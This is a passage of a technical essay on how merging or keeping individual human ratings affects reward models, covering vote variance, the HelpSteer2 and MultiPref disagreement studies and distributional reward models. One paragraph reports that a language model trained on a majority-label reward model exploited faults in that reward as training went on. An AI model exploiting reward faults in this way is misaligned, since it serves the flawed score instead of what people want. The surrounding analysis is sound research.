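With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less. In an example from the paper, 80% of people prefer the first answer. A single vote is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If raters may also call a tie, the label could instead be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Its average is still 0.8, but its variance is only 0.06. The mean of five independent votes has an even lower variance, 0.032. Liu and colleagues prove that unbiased graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than votes, so a given type of model has no more room to fit random noise in the data.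 This agrees with the weak result for one rater per answer in the toxicity experiment, since a single rating is noisier.

Liu and colleagues justify the assumption with Galton's ox, whose weight was a fact that each visitor estimated. The assumption is true by definition for a simple vote by randomly chosen people, but a graded label satisfies it only if the label matches the share of people who prefer an answer. If two answers were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, everyone might call the correct one "slightly better". That would give a label of 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer it, because the label would measure how strongly people prefer the answer rather than how many do.

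Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the rating a clear meaning, but it asks people to guess what others like. The women in Leder and colleagues' study could guess others' preferences fairly well for faces and much less well for abstract art. Some raters would also stop reporting their own preferences, which a personal reward model would need.

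### Where the toxicity experiment departs from the theory

Ali and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the five-point ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. As explained earlier, the best response to a reward r multiplies an answer's starting probability π₀ by e^(r/β) and rescales. If we solve that for the reward, we get

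r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a separate reward. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The loss for votes therefore still has the property derived above, but the researchers first had to turn ratings of single answers into wins and losses. They counted the higher-rated answer as the winner whether it led by one point or four.

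After this step, rewards no longer follow the mean ratings. In the earlier example, answer A had ratings of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, answer B had 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and both means were 3.2. If a developer compared every rating of A with every rating of B, A would win 14 times, lose 10 times and tie once. Without the tie, training would aim for a reward gap of log(14/10), or 0.34. Averaging would produce a tie and therefore no training pair. Majority vote would give B a 3 and choose between 5 and 1 for A at random, so either answer could win.

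Raters' strictness also affects the pairs. It cancels out when one person chooses between two answers, but each of Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five answers from a pool of about 1,760, so hardly anyone would have rated both answers to a given prompt. An answer could win because a lenient person rated it and a strict person rated the other. Averaging reduces this problem. Keeping all the ratings also reduces it, because these chance differences tend to cancel across pairs, but using one rater per answer does not.

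Majority vote also works poorly with so few people and so many options. Three people who rate an answer 2, 3 and 5 have no majority, and two people who disagree never have one. The researchers broke such ties by choosing a label at random, which is the same as choosing a rater at random. If three people picked independently among five equally popular options, they would all differ 48% of the time. Real ratings are less evenly spread, but ties must still have been common. This probably explains why majority vote did little better than one rater per answer. The 53% advantage over majority vote may therefore be smaller when people choose between two answers, as in most preference datasets. With such datasets, researchers can also directly compare reward models trained on merged labels with those trained on separate labels.

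### What majority vote does to a close call

Training on the vote share of a three-to-two split moves the reward gap, d, toward 0.41, but a majority vote gives that split the same label as a unanimous win. The loss for a win is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so this label alone would push the gap toward infinity. In practice, other comparisons limit the gap, because a reward model usually can't score each comparison independently.

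Suppose the reward model has to assign the same gap to many similar comparisons, and 60% of the population prefer the first answer in each. The majority of a five-person panel will prefer that answer about 68% of the time. The reward model fits this higher rate, so its gap becomes log(0.683/0.317), or 0.77, instead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Larger panels exaggerate the gap more.

| Share who prefer the first answer | Gap from separate votes | Gap from majorities of 5 | Gap from majorities of 25 |
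|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.64 | 4.0 |

For close votes and large panels of m people, the gap is about 0.8√m times too large. If the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77, training a language model on the reward with β at 0.1 multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's by about 2,100 instead of 58.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2024), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out the consequences for a simple classifier. In their model, the probability that a rater answers "yes" to an item with features x is

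P(yes) = σ(θ · x)

where the vector θ says how much each feature counts. Its direction determines which answer most people would give to an item, and its length determines how lopsided the votes are. Everyone shares the same θ. As long as fresh raters judge each item, it makes no difference to the mathematics whether the 40% who dissent have different tastes or have made mistakes. A calibrated classifier, one whose stated probabilities match how often people say yes, reports 60% in both cases.

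Cheng and colleagues proved that training on all the labels recovers both the direction and the length of θ. Majority labels give the right direction, but they make θ too long by a factor that grows with √m. They therefore preserve the ranking of answers but lose how closely people were divided. To correct this by shrinking the rewards or raising β, a developer would have to know how many people voted on each item and how their choices depend on the reward. Cheng and colleagues show that different combinations of panel size, reward scale and rater behavior can produce the same majority labels.

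Majority vote also wastes data. With n items and m raters, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/(nm) when training uses all the labels, but only as 1/(n√m) when it uses majorities. A majority label adds information only if the vote could have gone either way, and with a large panel this is true of only about one item in √m. Going from one rater to 25 therefore improves a majority-trained classifier about as much as going from one rater to five improves one trained on all labels.

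The advantage of separate labels depends on having the right formula for people's choices. Suppose raters press a random button 10% of the time. Even when one answer is plainly better, only 95% of votes will go to it, but the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the share can approach 100%. This mismatch causes an error that more raters per item can't remove. The majority vote of many raters is still almost always right about the clear cases, so the direction estimated from majority votes keeps improving as m grows. Cheng and colleagues regard this as an argument for cleaning data when nobody can model how raters behave. They also describe an alternative: estimate the shape of the choice formula from the data, then use it to train on all the labels. In theory this restores the faster rate.

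They tested these predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels per photograph. As the number of labelers grew, training on all the labels gave clearly better classifications and more accurate probabilities than training on each photograph's majority label. They measured both against the labelers' answers, not the birds' true species, so a classifier scored well by matching people, which is what a reward model should do.

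In a second test, the researchers used neural networks as artificial raters. Training on all of the networks' labels also worked better than Dawid and Skene's method, which weights raters by estimated reliability. That method did better when the researchers kept its estimated probabilities instead of reducing them to a single answer.

### When merging helps

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, assume that every item has one correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. Merging labels by majority vote reduces the error rate but leaves fewer examples. With three raters who are each wrong 20% of the time, merging roughly halves the error rate. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35.2% of the time, so merging removes two-thirds of the labels for a small gain in accuracy. They conclude that separate labels are better when raters are few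 or often wrong, and merged labels when raters are many or accurate. Their proof compares upper limits on the error under each approach, and actual errors may be far below those limits.

Their own tests support only half of this. On CIFAR-10N, a dataset in which three people labeled each photograph and about 18% of labels were wrong, a classifier using a standard loss reached 89.77% accuracy when trained on separate labels and 89.52% when trained on the majority vote. Over three training methods, the difference had a p-value of 0.708. Wei and colleagues say this lets them reject the hypothesis of no difference because the value is above 0.05, but rejecting it requires a value below 0.05, so the test found no reliable advantage for separate labels.

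The evidence for merging is better on CIFAR-10H, a similar dataset with around 50 labels per photograph and fewer errors. Majority vote beat separate labels there both with fewer than 15 raters (p = 0.033) and with more (p < 0.001). Simulated errors on small datasets gave mixed results. With a 40% error rate and three raters, separate labels won on the German dataset, 68.3% to 65.8%, but lost on the Breast dataset, 92.1% to 96.1%.

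Cheng and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, but found the opposite. On the full dataset they saw little difference, because raters were unanimous about more than 80% of the photographs. They then kept only the 441 photographs on which at most 90% of raters agreed, and separate labels did better on those. The two teams' methods also differed. Wei and colleagues trained a whole neural network to name the correct object, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ready-made features and scored it against what individual raters had said. When a photograph plainly shows a cat, a dissenting label is an error, and merging removes it. When a photograph is blurry enough to divide people, their disagreement is part of what Cheng and colleagues were trying to predict. Preferences between chatbot answers are usually more like labels for the blurry photograph, although a choice between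 a correct and an incorrect calculation is more like labeling the cat.

### Disputed posts and false confidence

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines how these choices affect a classifier of harmful language. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The study trained one classifier on majority labels, one on vote shares, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The third classified a new post by averaging the outputs for all the annotators.

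| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Annotator outputs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hate-or-offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The study treats the drop in accuracy on disputed posts as a failure that no training method repaired, but it measured accuracy against the majority label, which is itself uncertain with only three annotators. Suppose two-thirds of the population would call a post offensive and the rest would call it hate speech. Among posts like this on which three annotators split, the majority label would match the popular view only two-thirds of the time. A classifier that always predicted the popular view would therefore score 67%, so 57.9% should be compared with a ceiling closer to 67% than to 100%.

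We shouldn't expect vote shares to raise this accuracy either. In a vote of two to one, the label with the largest share is the majority label, so both kinds of training favor the same answer. The benefit appears in the classifier's confidence instead. On posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence in wrong answers was 71% when trained on majority labels and 65% when trained on vote shares. Averaging the annotator outputs lowered confidence further, but it also merged the separate opinions again just before the accuracy test.

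The study argues that the annotators had different thresholds for hate speech and hadn't simply misread the posts. Annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs split between "hate speech" and "offensive", more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This overlap is good evidence that they were reacting to the same thing, but it doesn't show that their thresholds were stable. Someone unsure whether a slur amounts to hate speech may mark the same slur again next week but choose a different label.

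The study acknowledges that three labels per post can't show whether an unusual label was a slip or a considered view. The data could answer part of the question, though, because each of the 106 annotators had labeled at least 50 training posts. An annotator who chose "hate speech" more often than colleagues did on the same posts, in both halves of their work, would have a lower threshold rather than a run of slips. This comparison would identify consistently strict or lenient annotators, but only repeat labels could show whether an annotator's unusual label for a particular post was a considered view.

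## HelpSteer2 and MultiPref: disagreement in reward-model data

Few public datasets contain several people's judgments of the same chatbot answers. Two that do are HelpSteer2, the Nvidia dataset described earlier, and MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs of answers. Both originally came with only merged labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual ratings and concluded that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than mistakes. If they are right, merging the ratings in these datasets mainly discards information about what people want.

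| | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score each answer on a five-point scale | Say which answer is better, and whether slightly or significantly, or call a tie |
| Raters per item | 3 to 5 | 2 experts and 2 crowdworkers |
| Total raters | About 1,000 | About 200 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.389 | 0.268 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 24% | 39% |

Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

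κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters of the same item) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Because this version of kappa is much like ICC(1), the Spearman–Brown formula can be used to estimate the reliability of averaged ratings, which is roughly 0.66 for three HelpSteer2 raters and 0.59 for four MultiPref raters.

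### How HelpSteer2 reached high agreement

Nvidia's own figures for HelpSteer2 are much higher than 0.389. Wang and colleagues report that kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after they improved the rating process, and 0.791 after a last round of filtering. Some of this gain probably came from fewer misunderstandings, since the team clarified its instructions. But the team also applied the filter described earlier, which keeps the three closest ratings, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset leaves out about half of the ratings.

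Selecting ratings for agreement raises kappa regardless of why the raters disagreed. Suppose five people toss coins to label an answer good or bad. At least three coins always match, so keeping the three closest labels gives a kappa of 1, even though nobody has read the answer. The rise to 0.791 is therefore weak evidence that the discarded ratings were mistakes. Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement samples before their analysis, which increased the dataset from about 10,000 pairs to about 12,000.

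### Why raters disagreed

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. HelpSteer2 raters had scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

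The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
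| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

By the researchers' count, factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt ready for input.

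### Does a plausible cause rule out noise?

The frequency of disagreement doesn't show whether raters made mistakes or had different preferences. If everyone wanted the same answer but picked the wrong one 10% of the time, three raters would split on 27% of pairs and four raters on 34%, not far from the 24% and 39% in the two datasets. Such raters would have a kappa of about 0.64, however, so the real raters disagreed more than this example can explain.

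A more serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the answers, and their list has no entry for tired or careless raters. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the chatbot's answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously than others. If a rater clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a reader who saw that one answer had 356 words and the other 53 would still attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ somewhat in length or format, even when raters agree. Coding some of the pairs raters agreed on would have shown whether these differences are more common when raters disagree.

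Three of the researchers tested the list on 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, although the test was strict because they had to choose exactly the same set of causes. The frequencies are also rough, since a share of 38% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it comes from 100 pairs per dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues published the reasons Nvidia's raters wrote for their choices, so researchers could compare those reasons with the inferred causes.

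The correctness ratings cast some doubt on the conclusion that raters disagreed mostly over length and format. If that were so, they should agree more about correctness than about helpfulness, but kappa in the first round of HelpSteer2 ratings was 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) later found that individual ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of answers for correctness and 43% for helpfulness. Many raters may have overlooked factual errors, in which case Zhang and colleagues' 24% for errors is too low. Or raters may have let their overall opinion of an answer decide its correctness score, since correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94 in the final dataset.

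Other evidence weakly suggests that the raters were paying attention. In MultiPref, all the raters gave the same judgment about harmlessness on 87% of pairs, which they couldn't have done by clicking at random. But many pairs probably contained nothing harmful, and a hurried rater would have called those ties too.

*Whose Gold?* compares MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, both groups agreed internally, but they chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Different standards could explain this, but so could rater error. Opposite winners would be about as common if all four raters had the same preferences and each chose wrongly 18% of the time. A better test would count every pair on which the four raters split two to two. If the groups don't differ, only a third of those splits should have both experts on one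 side and both crowdworkers on the other.

Researchers have also started from the opposite assumption with the same data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability, with averages of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a rater can get a low score for consistently preferring shorter answers than other raters do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats labels that contradict the recorded preference as errors. It accepts disagreement as valid only if the order of the answers stays the same, as when one rater calls them good and normal and another calls them good and bad. If two people sincerely prefer opposite answers, this rule treats one of their preferences as an error.

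Asking raters to judge the same pairs again would be the best test, but neither dataset includes repeat judgments. The nearest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use remembered information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" choices. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the pairs with significant preferences on both sides (15% and 11%) are better evidence of taste than the larger totals of 24% and 39%, which include mild dissent.

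### Training on merged and separate ratings

Zhang and colleagues next examined how reward models score diverging pairs. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, using either one merged label per item or every rater's label as a separate example. They tested each model on 500 pairs excluded from its training data and counted how often it gave the higher reward to the answer a rater had chosen.

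Training on all labels instead of merged labels hardly changed accuracy. On MultiPref, Bradley–Terry models reached 0.663 with merged labels and 0.648 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, models trained by squared error reached 0.669 and 0.675, respectively. With 500 test pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The maximum possible accuracy is also low when the test includes every rater's label, because no reward model can match more than three of four raters who split three to one.

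The size of the rewards changed much more. The table shows the average difference in reward for the squared-error models, and the average probability the Bradley–Terry models gave to the answer they scored higher. "Agreed preference" means that nobody rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" means that most raters called the pair a tie.

| | Merged labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, squared error: agreed preference | 1.57 | 0.68 |
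| HelpSteer2, squared error: agreed tie | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry: agreed preference | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry: agreed tie | 67% | 63% |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry: agreed preference | 79% | 67% |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry: agreed tie | 66% | 58% |

For the squared-error models, the gap fell by 57% on agreed preferences and by 60% on agreed ties, so smaller rewards don't necessarily show that the models had learned to be cautious about disputed pairs. Multiplying all the merged model's rewards by 0.4 would give nearly the same result, and it would not help identify the pairs people disagree about.

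The theory in the previous section doesn't predict this shrinkage, because training on separate scores and training on their mean lead to the same best reward. Two differences in training may explain it. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard way of merging ratings as majority vote, which gives more extreme targets than a mean. They also kept the version of each model that performed best during training, which may have been an earlier version with smaller rewards when the labels were noisier.

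On diverging HelpSteer2 pairs, the reward model trained with squared error on merged labels had an average reward gap of 1.22 between the two answers. When raters had significant preferences for opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the 1.57 for agreed preferences than to the 0.86 for ties. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to favor one side's answer almost as strongly as an answer that everyone preferred.

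Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divisive. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 with merged labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489. The squared-error models also scored below 0.5, at 0.488 and 0.481.

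In a newer comparison, Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref with either vote shares or majority labels and found a larger difference between the two. Models trained on majority labels scored higher on RewardBench, whose pairs have an intended winner (75.9% to 71.7%), but those trained on vote shares scored higher on PPE-P, which tests human preferences (59.3% to 57.1%). Vote shares also gave more accurate probabilities on PPE-P, with an average squared error of 0.236 instead of 0.295.

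Fang and colleagues then used these reward models to train a language model. With the reward model trained on majority labels, answer quality soon began to fall because the language model was exploiting faults in the reward. This did not happen as quickly with the reward model trained on vote shares. The two reward models had been about equally good at choosing the best of several finished answers, so that simpler test would not have revealed the problem. Both tests used another reward model to measure answer quality, so neither shows whether people with different tastes were satisfied.

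### Predicting a spread of scores

To represent disagreement directly, Zhang and colleagues also trained two distributional reward models. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, on the assumption that raters' opinions follow a normal distribution. For answers A and B, the difference in a rater's opinion is then

r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ is the correlation between opinions of the two answers. People who like one of two similar answers will probably like the other, so the researchers based ρ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. They used it only during training.

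Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. Negative differences beyond −0.5 are labeled the same way, as preferences for B. The predicted share of raters who choose a label is the area under the normal curve between that label's cutoffs. For example, suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and ρ is 0.

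| Standard deviation of each answer | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 52% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 19% |

The means are the same in both rows, but with the larger standard deviation almost a fifth of raters significantly prefer B. Training adjusts μ and σ to bring the predicted shares q close to the observed shares p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss:

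loss = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum is over the five labels. The cutoffs also deal with the scaling problem described earlier, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes how many raters have a significant preference.

To predict which answer people prefer, the model compares μ_A with μ_B. To find divisive pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treat low values as a warning. They chose λ, the weight on the standard deviations, using 500 other pairs.

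The five-class model needs scores for single answers, so it was trained only on HelpSteer2, with the same kind of loss. It predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It ranks the answer with the higher expected score first and measures divisiveness by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. In the example from the start, answer A had scores of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, and answer B had 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A perfect five-class model would give both an expected score of 3.2, but A's divisiveness would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's would be 0.

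| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection (AUROC) | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Older mean-and-variance model | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
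| Five-class model | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The older mean-and-variance model comes from research on hidden context, meaning influences on ratings that are missing from a reward model's input. It uses only which response won, not ties or the strength of preferences. Using those details raised accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points. The five-class model detected divisive pairs best, but its score of 0.648 means that, given a divisive pair and a non-divisive one, it would still rate the wrong pair as more divisive about 35% of the time.

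One of the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested makes the new mean-and-variance model's advantage on MultiPref look smaller. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had an AUROC of 0.400, which means it tended to give divisive pairs larger reward gaps than other pairs. If large gaps were treated as the sign of disagreement, its AUROC would be 0.600, close to the new model's 0.615. Nobody would have known to reverse the rule without seeing the result, but the result shows that a single reward can contain some information about disagreement.

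Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model to search WildBench, a collection of user requests for testing chatbots. Of the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive, 42% had led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, and 16% were open to several readings. The model evidently found some recognizable kinds of dispute, but the researchers did not report how common these are among the remaining prompts.

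### Predicted variance includes more than taste

A mean-and-variance model learns how much individual ratings of an answer vary, which includes both taste and occasion noise. The opinionated and erratic raters described earlier both have a variance of 0.70 around the shared preference. A perfect model would therefore predict σ² = 0.70 for both groups, although taste makes up 0.30 of that variance in one group and none of it in the other. Likewise, an answer with a joke that half the raters dislike and an answer with a false claim that half the raters overlook could get the same prediction.

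A reward model's lack of knowledge can also increase the variance. Suppose it can't check arithmetic and is given many similar calculations, half of them right and half wrong. Every rater gives the right ones a 5 and the wrong ones a 1. The best prediction for each calculation is then a 50% chance of each score. The five-class model would give these calculations a divisiveness of 0.25, the highest possible value, even though the raters never disagreed.

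*Diffusion Reward Models* contains evidence that predicted spread includes this kind of uncertainty. Its reward model starts with random noise and refines it into a possible score, and repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have several peaks. Wang and colleagues had the model choose among answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then discarded the 30% of choices it was least certain about. This raised average accuracy on the rest by 2.8 percentage points, and accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 50.8% to 57.0%. Taste has little to do with whether a mathematical answer is correct, so the spread must partly reflect the model's uncertainty about the facts.

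Their model also predicted several separate groups of scores more often when raters disagreed more. It did so for 37.6% of HelpSteer2 answers on which raters differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. However, the first figure means that the model often predicted a split where raters roughly agreed.

Few raters judged each answer, so the human data can also suggest splits that don't exist in the population. Wang and colleagues found separate clusters of helpfulness ratings on 28% of HelpSteer2 answers. Suppose 40% of people would give an answer the middle score, 20% would give each neighboring score, and 10% would give each extreme. This distribution has a single peak, but if three people rate the answer, there is a 40% chance that their ratings will have a gap, such as 2, 2 and 4.

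A predicted variance may not add much information to the predicted mean. Fang and colleagues found that when they trained a mean-and-variance model only on which response won, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding quality labels to the training data weakened the correlation.

### Prompts with more than one good answer

If reward models handle disagreement badly, their predictions should be worse for open-ended prompts than for prompts with one right answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Binary* (2024), using 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The correlation between their average estimate and a widely used reward model's predictions was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several.

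The average error in the predicted vote share was also larger for prompts with several correct answers (0.263, against 0.163). This is useful confirmation because a correlation can fall when the true values vary less, a problem the average error doesn't have. However, the test compares the model with three people's guesses about other people's preferences. The women who guessed other people's taste in abstract art did poorly, and guesses about chatbot answers may be no better.

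Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct the model without collecting more human ratings. They had a language model produce ten votes on each training pair and calculated a margin m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The new loss was

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

so training demanded a larger gap where the artificial voters agreed. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.572 to 0.626 and hardly changed for the others. There were only 106 such prompts in the test, so the size of this gain is uncertain, and a language model's votes may not match the disagreements of real people.

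Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more ratings per item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of ten pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgments. Jiang and colleagues then compared the mean ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. These scores correlated less with the mean ratings when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's main claim, that language models give very similar answers, but not the human ratings.

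Some of this drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate for all answers. Suppose opinionated raters score the answers, and a reward model's score is the shared preference plus an unrelated error, each with a variance of 0.30. The model's scores would have a correlation of 0.68 with the mean of 25 ratings. Among answers of similar quality, the variance of the shared preference might be only 0.10, and the correlation would then fall to 0.44 even though the model's errors are no larger.

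Choosing answers with high disagreement has a similar effect, because it leaves out answers that nearly everyone rated 1 or 5, so the remaining means differ less. The smallest high-disagreement group also contained only 15 of the 750 answers (2%). Comparing the size of the errors would better test whether reward models do worse on divisive answers. The ratings are still valuable, because 25 people show the spread of opinion much better than three to five can.

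In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether chatbot answers were acceptable, so participants could accept several answers to the same prompt. For each of 107 prompts about topics such as culture and religion, three participants judged three answers. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more participants. A developer who kept only the most popular answer would discard the others.

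The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, 72% of answers would have had majority support, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The result therefore shows that these participants accepted many answers, but not that they agreed about which ones were acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence of real differences. For example, when asked about the country's independence, a person could defend either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

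Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and training one doesn't have to discard the less popular answers. A model that predicts how many people accept an answer would give two equally acceptable answers the same reward. A developer loses this information by recording only a winner for each prompt. Forcing raters to choose between the two dates would record disagreement even if every rater considered both acceptable.

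## Raters with opposed preferences: what a single reward learns

When raters want opposite things, the winning answer can depend on whether developers ask for scores or for choices. For example, 60% of raters might value chatbot answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The mean rating is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B, so a reward model trained on scores favors B. If the same people choose between the answers and always pick the one they value more, A gets 60% of the votes and a Bradley–Terry reward model puts A ahead by 0.41. The results differ because counting choices leaves out the strength of each preference, which averaged scores include.

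Noise in the ratings restores some information about how strongly people feel, because people who barely care often pick the other answer, while people who care a great deal rarely do. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with these values as rewards, the first group picks A only 73% of the time and the second group almost never does. A's share falls to 44%, and B wins. But strong feelings have a limited effect because each person has only one vote. Once the first group picks A more than 83% of the time, A wins no matter how strongly the second group feels.

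### Are the scores comparable?

When we average B's ratings to get 4.0, we assume that ten points from one rater count ten times as much as one point from another. If we rescale each rater's scores so that their favorite answer gets 1 and the other gets 0, A has the higher mean, 0.6 to B's 0.4. We can't tell from the ratings alone which scale is right.

Sometimes there are good reasons outside the ratings to compare how much is at stake for different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves high-income students a few seconds of reading, but low-income students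 may not find out how to pay for college. Most people would probably say the low-income students have more at stake. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters who know their scores will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate.

We can't tell from noisy choices alone which of two raters has the stronger preference. The Bradley–Terry model measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own noise, so a careful rater with a mild preference looks the same as a careless rater with a strong one. Most of the theory below assumes that all raters are equally noisy.

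### Hidden context and the Borda count

A student's family income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context: anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity, the instructions they followed and their mood that day all qualify. The researchers proved that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

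BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a beats b)

The sum runs over all n answers b, with a tie of one half when a meets itself. The reason is short. The training loss is smallest when the reward model predicts the right total number of wins for every answer:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. The result assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

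With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but adding a third answer can change that. Suppose C is a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B, and people choose without noise.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

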